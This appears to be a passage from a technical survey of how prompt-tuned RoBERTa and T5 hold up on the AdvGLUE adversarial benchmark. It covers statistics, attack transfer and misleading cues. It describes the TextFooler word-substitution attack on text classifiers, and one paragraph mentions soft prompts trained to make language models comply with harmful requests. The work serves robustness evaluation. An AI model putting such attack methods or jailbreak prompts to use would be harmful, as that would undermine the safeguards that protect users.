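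Let F(X) be the model's confidence in the correct label for a text X. TextFooler deletes each word w in turn and computes its importance, in the simplest case, as

I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w).

The attack starts with the most important word. It collects up to 50 synonyms and drops those that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much according to an automatic measure. If any remaining synonyms make the model's answer wrong, the attack uses whichever of them stays closest to the original meaning and stops. Otherwise, it uses the synonym that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

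On a dataset of film-review sentences, this attack reduced the accuracy of a fully fine-tuned BERT from 86.0% to 11.5%. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) used the same attack on a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, and its accuracy on SST-2 fell from 93.8% to 7.8%. TextBugger, which makes typos, reduced the same model's accuracy to 31.5%. To test a soft prompt this way, the attacker would treat the prompt and the frozen model as one system and change only the input text.

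These scores are far lower than RoBERTa's 45.3% on AdvSST-2, but they measure something different. The attack runs a separate search for each test sentence and stops only when the model fails or there are no words left to try. These scores therefore estimate how often an attacker with access to the model could make it fail, whereas a score on AdvGLUE measures how many existing attacks also work on it.

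Adaptive attacks also lack the annotator check that AdvGLUE's examples went through. Jin and colleagues report that people classify TextFooler's texts correctly. But when Wang, Xu and colleagues applied their stricter rule to TextFooler's output for SST-2, annotators rejected 63% of the texts they saw, even though those with too many changed words had already been removed. If the same share of the successful attacks on RoBERTa-base were invalid, only about 32 of the 86 points it lost would come from valid examples. This estimate is rough because the two sets of altered texts went through different filters, but it indicates that 7.8% is probably much too pessimistic.

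Another drawback is the amount of computation required. The attack on BERT needed an average of 166 queries per review sentence. At that rate, attacking SST-2's 872 development sentences with five prompts would take about 720,000 runs of the model, compared with 740 for all of AdvSST-2.

### Comparability and fairness

The main advantage of a fixed test set is that results from different studies are comparable, because every model and adaptation method is tested on the same items. An adaptive attack produces different altered texts for each prompt, so the difference between two scores depends partly on how well the attack searched for those texts.

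That comparability comes with a bias against models related to the surrogates. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this bias with 18 models and four datasets. They used one model at a time to filter the data, removing items that simple classifiers could solve using that model's internal representations, and then tested all the models on the remaining items. Stronger filtering models made the remaining items harder for all models, but scores fell much further for models that shared the filtering model's pretraining. The ranking of the other models was also unstable. The procedure tended to keep items on which human annotators disagreed, which AdvGLUE's four-of-five rule should largely prevent.

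Wang, Xu and colleagues respond to the fairness concern by arguing that their transfer check selects weaknesses common to many models. As evidence, they note that ELECTRA, which was not a surrogate, has a lower average than RoBERTa across AdvGLUE's five tasks. However, ELECTRA matches or beats RoBERTa on SST-2, QQP and QNLI. The items clearly transfer to other models, but that doesn't make them equally hard for all models. RoBERTa-base is closely related to two of the three surrogates, while T5 is related to none.

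Another problem with a fixed test set is that newer models may have seen it in pretraining, and AdvGLUE's development items have been public since 2021. RoBERTa and T5 came out in 2019, so they cannot have seen these items. Exposure may affect newer models' results less than feared. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on GLUE and ANLI items with words removed or shuffled, and found no link between signs of earlier exposure and robustness. Their strongest evidence comes from 368 new items that no model can have seen. Removing or shuffling words differs from a targeted attack, so this finding is only partial evidence about AdvGLUE.

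The AdvGLUE leaderboard has had no new entry since July 2022, but researchers still use a successor, AdvGLUE++. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, measures robustness on AdvGLUE++, which includes SST-2 and QQP. It reports the drop in performance from each clean item to its altered version, which is a better measure than adversarial accuracy alone because it accounts for how well the model did before the attack. The testing service aiXamine scores language models on the QNLI part of AdvGLUE++.

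Selecting test items by their difficulty for particular models is also still common. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) kept the groups of tasks on which three named frontier models did worst. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a medical safety benchmark, compares the model families used in filtering with outside models to check for the bias this selection can cause. The comparison includes only three general-purpose outside models, and the families differ greatly in ability, so it can't isolate the effect of the filtering.

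Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, try to combine the advantages of both kinds of test. They place items and models on one scale, where a model with ability θ passes an item of difficulty β with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)). They use nine reference models to fix the difficulty of each item. When a model falls outside the range of the existing items, they add new ones by searching for items that the model passes about half the time, not for its worst failures. So far they have applied this to language models that generate varied answers, for example in tests of refusing harmful requests. A soft prompt on RoBERTa gives the same answer to the same text every time, so the method would need another source of variation, such as prompts tuned with different seeds.

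## Scoring the tuned prompts on adversarial data

Ackermann and Ohmer tuned five prompts on each of SST-2, QQP and QNLI, then tested them without further training on the matching AdvGLUE development set. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the five prompts' accuracy, in per cent.

| Task | Model | Clean data | Adversarial data | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 98.7 ± 2.6 | 45.3 ± 4.5 | 53.4 |
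| SST-2 | T5 | 94.0 ± 0.4 | 45.4 ± 3.3 | 48.6 |
| QQP | RoBERTa | 87.1 ± 0.2 | 37.2 ± 4.1 | 49.9 |
| QQP | T5 | 88.7 ± 1.1 | 59.2 ± 8.0 | 29.5 |
| QNLI | RoBERTa | 90.4 ± 0.2 | 45.1 ± 3.5 | 45.3 |
| QNLI | T5 | 92.4 ± 0.2 | 60.1 ± 3.1 | 32.3 |

They conclude from these scores that prompt tuning is not robust to adversarial data, and that RoBERTa falls below chance on all three sets while T5 stays above chance on two.

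The first conclusion is well supported, because even the smallest drop, T5's 29.5 points on QQP, is about five times the sampling error from having only 78 adversarial items. The second is much less certain, because it depends on whether a score on just 78 or 148 items falls above or below 50%.

### How far luck can move a score

AdvGLUE's items are a sample of those that the same attacks and filters could have produced. If a model would get a fraction p of all those items right, its score on n independent items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 50%, this is 4.1 percentage points for 148 items and 5.7 for 78. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of p.

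The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is slightly too narrow for sets this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that with 100 items it contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, among others. For an observed score s and z = 1.96, it runs between

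[s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Ackermann and Ohmer report only the spread in scores between prompts. We calculated the intervals below from their published averages and the set sizes, treating each average as the score of a single prompt on independent items.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy | 95% interval | Standard errors from 50% | Majority rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSST-2 | RoBERTa | 45.3 | 37.5 to 53.3 | −1.1 | 51.4 |
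| AdvSST-2 | T5 | 45.4 | 37.6 to 53.4 | −1.1 | 51.4 |
| AdvQQP | RoBERTa | 37.2 | 27.3 to 48.3 | −2.3 | 59.0 |
| AdvQQP | T5 | 59.2 | 48.1 to 69.4 | +1.6 | 59.0 |
| AdvQNLI | RoBERTa | 45.1 | 37.3 to 53.1 | −1.2 | 50.0 |
| AdvQNLI | T5 | 60.1 | 52.1 to 67.6 | +2.5 | 50.0 |

The three scores near 45% are compatible with chance, but they don't show that the models are at chance. Each corresponds to about 67 right answers out of 148, and coin tosses would do that badly or worse about one time in seven. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a simple Bayesian method that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. For 67 right answers out of 148, it gives a probability of about 87% that the true accuracy is below 50%, which is enough to suspect that the models do worse than chance but not to conclude it.

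Only two of the six intervals exclude 50%. RoBERTa's on AdvQQP lies below it, and T5's on AdvQNLI lies above it. Even these need some caution, because making six comparisons raises the chance that at least one interval excludes 50% by luck. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can correct for this with Holm's procedure, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons. The smallest here is T5's on AdvQNLI, at about 1.7%, which is how often coin flips would land at least that far from 50% in either direction. Multiplying it by six gives about 10%.

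RoBERTa's three scores give some evidence that it does worse than guessing on this kind of data, and the evidence is stronger when they are combined. Together they add up to about 163 right answers out of 374, or 43.5%, which is 2.5 standard errors below chance. However, much of the evidence comes from AdvQQP, which is the smallest set and the only one with unbalanced labels. Without it, the figure is 45.2%, only 1.7 standard errors below chance.

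### The paraphrase set needs a second baseline

AdvQQP has 46 non-equivalent and 32 equivalent pairs. T5 is only as accurate on it as a model that always answers "not equivalent", and RoBERTa is less accurate than a model that always answers "equivalent" or one that always answers "not equivalent".

Ackermann and Ohmer note the imbalance and give F1 scores in a footnote. With TP for the equivalent pairs that a model accepts, FP for the other pairs that it accepts and FN for the equivalent pairs that it rejects, the formula is

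F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

RoBERTa's F1 averages 39.4% over the five prompts and ranges from 36.4% to 44.4%. T5's averages 48.2% and ranges from 38.9% to 59.7%. Both averages are well below the 58.2% F1 from always answering "equivalent" (2 × 32 / (2 × 32 + 46) = 0.582). That comparison is a little unfair, because F1 doesn't count correct rejections and so favours a model that accepts every pair. Answering by coin flip would give an F1 of about 45%, which is slightly below T5's average and slightly above RoBERTa's.

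Accuracy and F1 together contain more information than either does separately. With 78 pairs and known label counts, they are enough to work out roughly how many pairs of each kind a model accepted:

| | Equivalent pairs accepted | Non-equivalent pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 16 of 32 (50%) | 33 of 46 (72%) |
| T5 | 15 of 32 (47%) | 15 of 46 (33%) |

These counts are approximate. They depend on the assumptions that F1 treats "equivalent" as the positive class, as is usual, and that the averages behave like the scores of one typical prompt. The second assumption is shaky for T5 because its five prompts differ so much.

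On AdvQQP, T5 labels real paraphrases as "equivalent" 14 percentage points more often than false ones, but the standard error of that gap is about 11 points, so T5 may or may not retain some ability on this dataset. RoBERTa labels false paraphrases as "equivalent" 22 points more often than real ones, a gap of about two standard errors. This gap is better evidence of inverted answers than the 37.2% accuracy, because a general bias towards "equivalent" would raise both rates together.

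So of the six accuracies, only T5's 60.1% on AdvQNLI exceeds both baselines by more than ordinary sampling error. T5's average accuracy is above chance on two of the three sets, as claimed, but the evidence supports better-than-chance performance on only one.

### Five prompts are not five times the data

All five prompts were scored on the same 148 texts, so their 740 answers can't be treated as 740 separate items when calculating the standard error. Doing so would give a standard error of 1.8 points, which would put RoBERTa's 45.3% on AdvSST-2 2.6 standard errors below chance. If the 148 texts happen to be unusually hard, every prompt will score lower, and tuning more prompts won't show that the texts are the reason.

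Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty into two parts. Miller's subject is a model that answers the same question several times, but the calculation also works for several prompts. Let x be the probability that a newly tuned prompt gets a particular item right. The variance of the average over K prompts and n items is then

[Var(x) + E(x(1 − x))/K] / n.

The first term measures how much the items differ in difficulty, and the second measures how much the score on each item varies across prompts. Adding prompts shrinks only the second term, while adding items shrinks both.

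In Miller's worked example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) = 1/12 and E(x(1 − x)) = 1/6. For 148 items, the standard error is 4.1 points with one prompt, 2.8 with five, and 2.4 with infinitely many. A single prompt tested on 444 items would also reach 2.4. In this example, at least, tuning extra prompts therefore reduces the standard error no more than tripling the test set would.

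The standard error of Ackermann and Ohmer's averages must lie between two extremes. If the five prompts always succeed and fail on the same items, it is 4.1 points, the cautious figure used for the table of intervals. If their successes are unrelated, it is 1.8 points. An average of 45.3% is rather low for five prompts guessing independently at random, but that is little evidence of how these prompts would do on another 148 items. The prompts' answers to each item would show which extreme is closer, but the paper gives only averages.

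*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes the same point about studies that vary only the training seed. In one example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Even if each model gives the same answers on every run, the second is not reliably better, because the number right would typically vary by about five on a fresh set of 100 questions.

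The standard deviations over prompts still show how much a result depends on the seed. They are much larger on the adversarial sets than on clean data, but this doesn't prove that attacks make prompts less stable. On a set of only 148 items, prompts that are equally good overall but fail on unrelated items would have a standard deviation of about 4 points when accuracy is near 50%. Only T5's 8.0 on AdvQQP is noticeably larger than the set size alone could produce, and a standard deviation from five values is very imprecise.

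### Items that share a source

All these calculations treat the items as independent, but a prompt that fails on one alteration of a text is likely to fail on the others too.

Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds the products of the deviations for every pair of items from the same source. In tests on three benchmarks, this made the standard error between 1.1 and 3 times as large. The biggest increase was on DROP, where 9,622 questions refer to only 588 passages. AdvGLUE has far fewer items per source, so its correction should be much smaller. If every AdvQNLI item had one other item from the same source, and the results within each pair had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would grow by a factor of √1.5, from 4.1 to 5.0 points. T5's score would then be 2.0 standard errors above chance instead of 2.5.

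Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors are also too small when there are few items, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage. Both methods require knowing which items share a source. The development set doesn't label the sources, so somebody would have to match the altered texts to their GLUE originals.

### Comparing two models on the same items

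On AdvQNLI, T5 is 15 points ahead of RoBERTa. If the two models had answered separate sets of 148 items, the standard error of that difference would be √(4.0² + 4.1²) = 5.7 points, and the lead would be 2.6 standard errors. On AdvQQP, the lead is 22 points, or 2.8 standard errors. The evidence that T5 outperforms RoBERTa is therefore stronger than the evidence that it outperforms guessing.

But both models answered the same items, and a paired test makes use of that. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard test for this situation, uses only the items on which exactly one model is right. If b is the number that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second does, the test statistic is

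χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

The counts below are invented. In both cases, model A gets 67 of 148 items right (45.3%) and model B gets 80 (54.1%).

| | Both right | Only B right | Only A right | Both wrong | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models mostly fail on the same items | 60 | 20 | 7 | 61 | 169/27 = 6.3 | 0.01 |
| Models fail on unrelated items | 35 | 45 | 32 | 36 | 169/77 = 2.2 | 0.14 |

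Both rows have the same accuracies, but only the first is good evidence that B is better. Readers can't tell from two published averages which row applies. When the models disagree on as few as 27 items, an exact binomial test is safer than χ², and here it gives a p-value of 0.02.

A paired comparison can usually detect smaller differences because models tend to find the same questions hard. Wang gives the example of a benchmark of 164 questions, close to AdvQNLI's size, on which a model scores 50%. An unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 points for significance, and a typical paired one needs 8. The gain may be smaller on AdvGLUE, because models related to RoBERTa, but none related to T5, were used to select its items, so RoBERTa and T5 may not find the same items hard.

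McNemar's test takes one answer per model and item. With five prompts per model, the natural extension is to take the share of T5's prompts that give the right answer on each item and subtract RoBERTa's share. The mean of these differences is T5's lead, and their standard deviation divided by √n is the standard error of that lead. For three or more models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) generalises the paired and clustered formulas to a single regression model, which would suit a study comparing prompt tuning, LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same adversarial items.

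### How many items a study needs

By convention, a study should have at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect it's looking for. To detect a true accuracy of 45% against a chance level of 50%, it needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784 independent items. The AdvGLUE development sets are far too small for this, and the full QQP test set, with 422 items, is also too small. The full test sets for SST-2 and QNLI, with 1,420 and 968 items, are large enough unless shared sources greatly reduce the number of independent items.

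If two models disagree on 20% of the items, the AdvQNLI development set can reliably detect a difference of about 10 points between them, and the full test set can detect a difference of about 4. If they disagree on half the items, the smallest detectable differences rise to about 16 and 6 points. Card and colleagues estimated that WNLI, a GLUE task with 147 test items, could detect differences of about 5 points, but their estimate was for models scoring near 94.5%, which rarely disagree.

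### What to report

Published averages leave several of these questions open, and most of the missing information costs nothing to provide. A report on tuned prompts and adversarial data should contain:

- the accuracy of every prompt, on the clean data and on each adversarial set, so that readers can see whether one seed is responsible for the average;
- the accuracy on the unaltered originals of the adversarial items, where they exist, because the whole clean dataset may be easier or harder than the texts that the attackers started from;
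- the number of items with each label and the number of distinct source texts;
- the chance level and the majority rate, and for F1 the score from always giving the positive answer;
- the counts of right and wrong answers for each label, which distinguish a model that leans towards one answer from one that confuses the two;
- an interval for the choice of items, calculated by source text if some items share one, and separately the standard deviation over prompts;
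- for any comparison between models or methods, the paired difference with its own standard error.

A file with each prompt's answer to each item would let readers calculate nearly all of this. It would have only 3,740 entries for Ackermann and Ohmer's three adversarial sets, two models and five prompts.

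## Finding out why a score falls below chance

A score reliably below 50% on a balanced two-class test set means that the model's answers are negatively correlated with the labels. Reversing every answer of a model that scores 37% would raise its score to 63%.

RoBERTa's scores of 45%, 37% and 45% on the three adversarial sets are some evidence of such a reversal. The builders of the test sets may have caused it by selecting items that models like RoBERTa get wrong, or the items may contain cues that usually go with one label in the training data and the other label in the test data. Even without a real reversal, a low score can result from a coding error or bad luck on a small test set.

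### How selection pushes accuracy below 50%

AdvGLUE kept a word change or rephrasing only if it fooled all three surrogate models. These examples resemble a true-or-false quiz made up entirely of questions one pupil got wrong. That pupil would score 0%, and a classmate who learned from the same textbook and shares many of the same misconceptions could easily score below 50%, while random guessing would score about 50%.

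If the tested model also gets a share t of these filtered items wrong, its accuracy on them is 1 − t, which is below 50% whenever t is more than one half. For a surrogate, t is 1 and the accuracy is 0%.

AdvGLUE also contains distraction and human-written items, which officially skipped the filter. If q is the filtered share of the set and a is the model's accuracy on the other items, then

accuracy = q(1 − t) + (1 − q)a.

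For AdvQNLI, Wang, Xu and colleagues list 612 filtered items out of 968 in the test set, so q is about 0.63. Assume that the development set has the same mix and that RoBERTa gets 60% of the unfiltered items right. Its accuracy of 45.1% then gives

0.451 = 0.63(1 − t) + 0.37 × 0.6,

so 0.63(1 − t) = 0.229, 1 − t = 0.36 and t = 0.64. In other words, about 64% of the filtered items would have to fool RoBERTa. The unfiltered items dilute the effect, so under these assumptions t has to exceed 56%, not just 50%, before the overall score falls below chance.

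The value of 0.6 for a is a guess and may be too high. Wang, Xu and colleagues report that a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-large scored 42% on distraction items, 38% on human-written items from a test suite called CheckList, and 35% on items from AdvSQuAD. The average of these scores, weighted by how often each type occurs in AdvQNLI, is about 40%, although the first two scores are themselves averages over several tasks. The table gives t for both values of a.

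| Test set | q | RoBERTa, a = 0.6 | RoBERTa, a = 0.4 | T5, a = 0.6 | T5, a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSST-2 | 0.66 | 62% | 52% | 62% | 52% |
| AdvQQP | 0.85 | 67% | 63% | 41% | 37% |
| AdvQNLI | 0.63 | 64% | 52% | 40% | 28% |

With a = 0.4, RoBERTa's t on AdvSST-2 and AdvQNLI is barely above one half, and the unfiltered items account for much of the low score. The sampling error is also large, since a standard error of 4.1 points on AdvQNLI accuracy becomes 4.1 / 0.63 = 6.5 points on t.

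The split between filtered and unfiltered items is also uncertain because the builders probably kept only the distraction items that fooled the surrogates. If they did, q for AdvQNLI rises to 0.86, and t is 57% when a = 0.6. Selection can therefore explain RoBERTa's scores with plausible values of t, but the published averages can't show that it is the whole explanation.

### Why the same items fool related models

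An attack that works on one model often fails on another, even a similar one. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) measured how often attacks that replace words with synonyms transfer among 63 text classifiers. On a news-topic task, examples that fooled one model of the BERT family (BERT, RoBERTa or ALBERT) fooled another about 40% of the time. Examples made against two older kinds of network, LSTMs and CNNs, fooled BERT-family models only 19% and 17% of the time.

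If t were 40%, accuracy on a two-class task would be 60%, which is above the 50% expected by chance. Ordinary transfer between related models therefore can't explain a below-chance score by itself. But AdvGLUE's filter raises t, because the alterations that fool several models are mostly those that transfer well.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose that 1,000 alterations fool one surrogate. Of these, 400 exploit a weakness that related models share, and each fools any given related model with probability 0.7. The other 600 each fool a related model with probability 0.2.

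1. Without a filter, a new related model gets 400 × 0.7 + 600 × 0.2 = 400 of the 1,000 wrong, or 40%.
2. The filter keeps only alterations that also fool two more surrogates. That leaves 400 × 0.7² = 196 of the first kind and 600 × 0.2² = 24 of the second.
3. A new related model gets 196 × 0.7 + 24 × 0.2 = 142 of these 220 wrong, or 65%.

AdvGLUE's figures suggest that its alterations differ in this way. If the other two surrogates each had an independent 40% chance of being wrong, 16% of the successful alterations would pass the transfer check, but for QNLI about 36% of the word-level ones passed. However, some of that excess must come from the choice of surrogates, because two of the three are built from RoBERTa.

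Even a near copy of a surrogate can answer many of the filtered items correctly. When Wang, Xu and colleagues retrained RoBERTa-large with a different seed, it scored 52% on the AdvQNLI test set. A model can also do very badly without closely resembling a surrogate. ELECTRA was not a surrogate, but it scored 23% on AdvGLUE's version of RTE, a two-class task.

### What related models have in common

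*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains transfer by distinguishing attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representations. It starts with a simple network f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the internal representation of input x and w is a vector of output weights. A second network computes the same function in different internal coordinates, with representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix.

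A data-space attack changes the input from x to x + δ. Both networks compute the same function, so they give the same output for the altered input, and the attack transfers perfectly. A representation-space attack adds δ to φ(x) instead. This changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, which are generally different.

If Q is a random rotation, the best representation-space attack on the first network is as likely to help the second as to harm it. Its effect on the second network is typically about √(2/(πH)) times as large as its effect on the first, where H is the width of the representation. For H = 768, that is about 3%.

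AdvGLUE's typos and synonyms are data-space attacks, so they can fool RoBERTa with a soft prompt even though the attackers never saw that prompt and RoBERTa's internal coordinates may differ from the surrogates'. Their success depends on whether the models respond to strange text in the same way. The proof doesn't show that they do, because it assumes that the two networks agree on every input. Two models that both score 90% on clean data agree on most ordinary sentences, but they could still differ on a typo such as "hu ge".

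Experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest that models with a common origin also stay similar internally. The researchers used a representation-space attack, training soft prompts to make language models comply with harmful requests. These prompts mostly failed on independently developed models of the same width, but they did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on three datasets for up to 800 steps. The average cosine similarity between the internal representations of any two of these versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

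This result doesn't apply directly to Ackermann and Ohmer's RoBERTa-base. The AdvGLUE paper implies that its surrogates were the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa-large has the same pretraining text and tokeniser as RoBERTa-base, but different weights and width. The question is therefore whether similar pretraining is enough to make data-space attacks transfer.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, tested this with image models. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They attacked each detector in two ways and ran the altered images through all the others. The table shows how many percentage points sharing each property added to the attacks' success rate when the other properties were held fixed.

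| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | +22.3 | +13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | +9.4 | +21.3 |
| Task training data | +3.2 | +19.0 |
| Broad architecture family | +3.7 | +7.1 |

These effects are large compared with the average success rates on another detector, which were only 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not erase the sensitivities a model acquires in pretraining. But they trained each detector only once, and text attacks may behave differently from small changes to pixels.

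If the pattern holds for text, RoBERTa-base with a soft prompt should be especially vulnerable to AdvGLUE, because its pretraining resembles that of the RoBERTa surrogates and its prompts were trained on the same GLUE data. T5 shares only the GLUE data with the surrogates. Ackermann and Ohmer similarly attribute T5's better scores to the choice of surrogates, and they suggest that the weakness arises in pretraining.

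Tokenisation may also matter. Yuan and colleagues found that transfer in their tests depended more on whether input was split into characters, word pieces or whole words than on a model's architecture, word embeddings or depth. RoBERTa and T5 both use word pieces but split text differently, so a typo can produce different fragments in each. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare ways of splitting text into word pieces, so the size of this effect is unknown.

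The task may matter too. Jin and colleagues tested their TextFooler attack and found that adversarial examples transferred between models more on an entailment task, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, than on film reviews. QNLI is closer to the entailment task, and SST-2 is closer to the film reviews.

### Misleading cues

A model can also score below chance when nobody used a surrogate model to choose the items. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) showed this for entailment in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models assume one sentence entails another whenever it contains all of the other's words. This rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" does too.

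They used sentence templates to generate a test set called HANS, which has 30,000 sentence pairs. Half of the pairs support the rule or a narrower version of it, and half contradict it. They then tested four models, including a fully fine-tuned BERT, that were trained on MNLI, an ordinary entailment dataset. All four almost always answered correctly when the rule gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for chance.

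This rule usually gives the right answer on the training data. Among the MNLI pairs whose second sentence uses only words from the first, the second sentence follows from the first in 2,158 pairs and doesn't in 261. A model that always applied the rule would be right on 89% of these pairs.

A model that always follows a cue has an accuracy equal to the share of test items in which the cue points to the right label. A model that always followed the rule would score 89% on those MNLI pairs, 50% on HANS as a whole and 0% on the half of HANS that contradicts it. A misleading cue therefore pushes the overall score below chance only if most of the test items contradict the cue, as items that people write to expose it usually do.

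The AdvSQuAD items in AdvQNLI are an extreme case. Their distracting sentences share many words with the question but never answer it, so the correct label is always "false" and a model that relies on shared words would get every item wrong. Of the 57 such items in the test set, the retrained BERT-large got six right (10.5%) and RoBERTa-large got 20 (35%).

Single words can be cues too. McCoy and colleagues note that "not" often appears in MNLI's contradictions, so a model may learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it occurs. One of AdvGLUE's distractions for entailment tasks is the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true". The surrogates gave a negative label to the human-written film review "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying," probably because of the last word.

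Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, observed that RoBERTa-large picked up the word-overlap cue during training. They used a written prompt with a blank for the answer and updated the model's weights, so this was not prompt tuning. Training on 512 examples per label raised the model's score on MNLI from 51.1% to 84.3% but lowered its score on HANS from 62.6% to 54.8%. On the pairs with shared words in a different order, its accuracy rose to 100% where the cue was right and fell below 10% where it was wrong.

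The same thing happened with paraphrases. After training on QQP, the model's F1 rose from 35.4 to 82.1 on ordinary question pairs but fell from 51.8 to 29.6 on PAWS, whose pairs share nearly all their words.

A soft prompt learns from the same kind of examples, so training rewards it for using the same cues. Freezing the model's weights may limit how well it can use them, but the evidence is indirect and mixed. When Utama and colleagues froze the bottom 18 layers, scores improved on HANS and PAWS but fell on a third word-overlap test.

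The effect of a cue can also vary greatly between training runs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes 100 BERT models that scored similarly on MNLI but ranged from 5% to 55% accuracy on HANS pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule. Scores on the adversarial sets varied much less across Ackermann and Ohmer's five prompts, but only some items in those sets contain such a cue, so the averages could hide large differences.

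Selection and misleading cues can also combine to lower a score. If the model used for filtering relies on a cue, removing the items it answers correctly leaves many that contradict the cue. Phang and colleagues suggest this as one reason their weakest models did slightly worse on data filtered with weak models than on data filtered with strong ones. A strong model correctly answers the items that contradict a simple cue, so the filter removes them.

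### False alarms

Swapped label names can cause the largest false drop in accuracy. If the training file uses 1 for "equivalent" and the test file uses 0, a prompt with a true accuracy of 90% appears to score 10%. The swap turns any accuracy s into 1 − s, so a true 55% becomes an apparent 45%, which looks much less suspicious.

Swapped labels in the AdvQNLI file can't explain why RoBERTa scores below chance there while T5 scores above it. Correcting the swap would raise RoBERTa from 45.1% to 54.9% but lower T5 from 60.1% to 39.9%. An error in RoBERTa's label words alone is still possible, but the same words gave 90.4% on clean QNLI.

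Label errors are also easy to make when the training and test sets have different numbers of classes. MNLI has three labels and HANS has two, so McCoy and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment". If a researcher converted only "contradiction", every "neutral" answer would count as wrong, and the model would seem to rely on word overlap more than it does.

Answers outside the label set have a similar effect. If T5 wrote no valid label for a quarter of the items and guessed on the rest, it would score 37.5%. Ranking only the label words prevents this.

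Balanced accuracy is a useful check when label counts are unequal, as on AdvQQP. It averages the accuracies on the two labels, so a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%. RoBERTa's balanced accuracy on the AdvQQP development set is about 39%, based on approximate counts inferred from its accuracy and F1.

Small test sets are the least exotic explanation, and sampling error alone could account for RoBERTa's scores on AdvSST-2 and AdvQNLI.

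### Tests that separate the causes

Four tests can distinguish most of these causes, and the first three need only existing data. The table shows the results to expect from each cause when it acts alone.

| Cause | Unaltered originals | Accuracy by attack type | Errors by label | Examples made against an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection through related surrogates | High | Low on filtered types, higher on the rest | Both labels | Clearly above 50% |
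| Misleading cue | High if the cue is absent or helpful | Low wherever the cue misleads, including handwritten items | Mostly one label if the cue always points the same way | Still low if the cue misleads there too |
| Swapped label names | About 100% minus clean accuracy | Low wherever the true accuracy is high | Both labels | Below 50% if the true accuracy is above it |
| Same answer for every adversarial item | High | Equal to that label's share in each type | One label always right, the other always wrong | Equal to that label's share |
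| Small sample | High | No stable pattern | No stable pattern | No reliable difference from 50% |

The first test is to run the same prompts, with the same code, on the original GLUE texts that the attackers altered. This is the quickest way to detect swapped labels, if the originals use the same label coding as the adversarial file. It also shows how many errors the alterations caused. If RoBERTa gets 90% of the originals right and t is 64%, the alterations turned between 54% and 64% of the items from right to wrong. Mamede and colleagues measure this directly by counting only images that a detector classified correctly before the attack. Human-written items have no originals, so they need separate treatment.

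The second test is to split the scores by attack type, using the method labels in the full AdvGLUE release. If selection through the official filter were the only cause, the filtered items would have the lowest scores. In the published results, the fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-large instead scores 50% to 60% on the filtered types and 35% to 42% on distractions, CheckList and AdvSQuAD. This points to misleading cues or to an unreported selection of the distraction items. These figures should not be compared with a chance level of 50%, because most of them are averages that include the three-label MNLI task, so a study of prompt tuning should report each task separately.

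The third test is to count the right and wrong answers for each label. On HANS, for example, the models were almost always right when the answer was "entailment" and almost always wrong when it was not. Selection usually produces errors on both labels, because attackers start from items with each label.

Relying on a cue can also push a score below chance. A model that labels two questions as paraphrases whenever they share many words will accept false paraphrases with similar wording and reject real ones with different wording. On AdvQQP, RoBERTa accepted false paraphrases more often than real ones, which fits both explanations.

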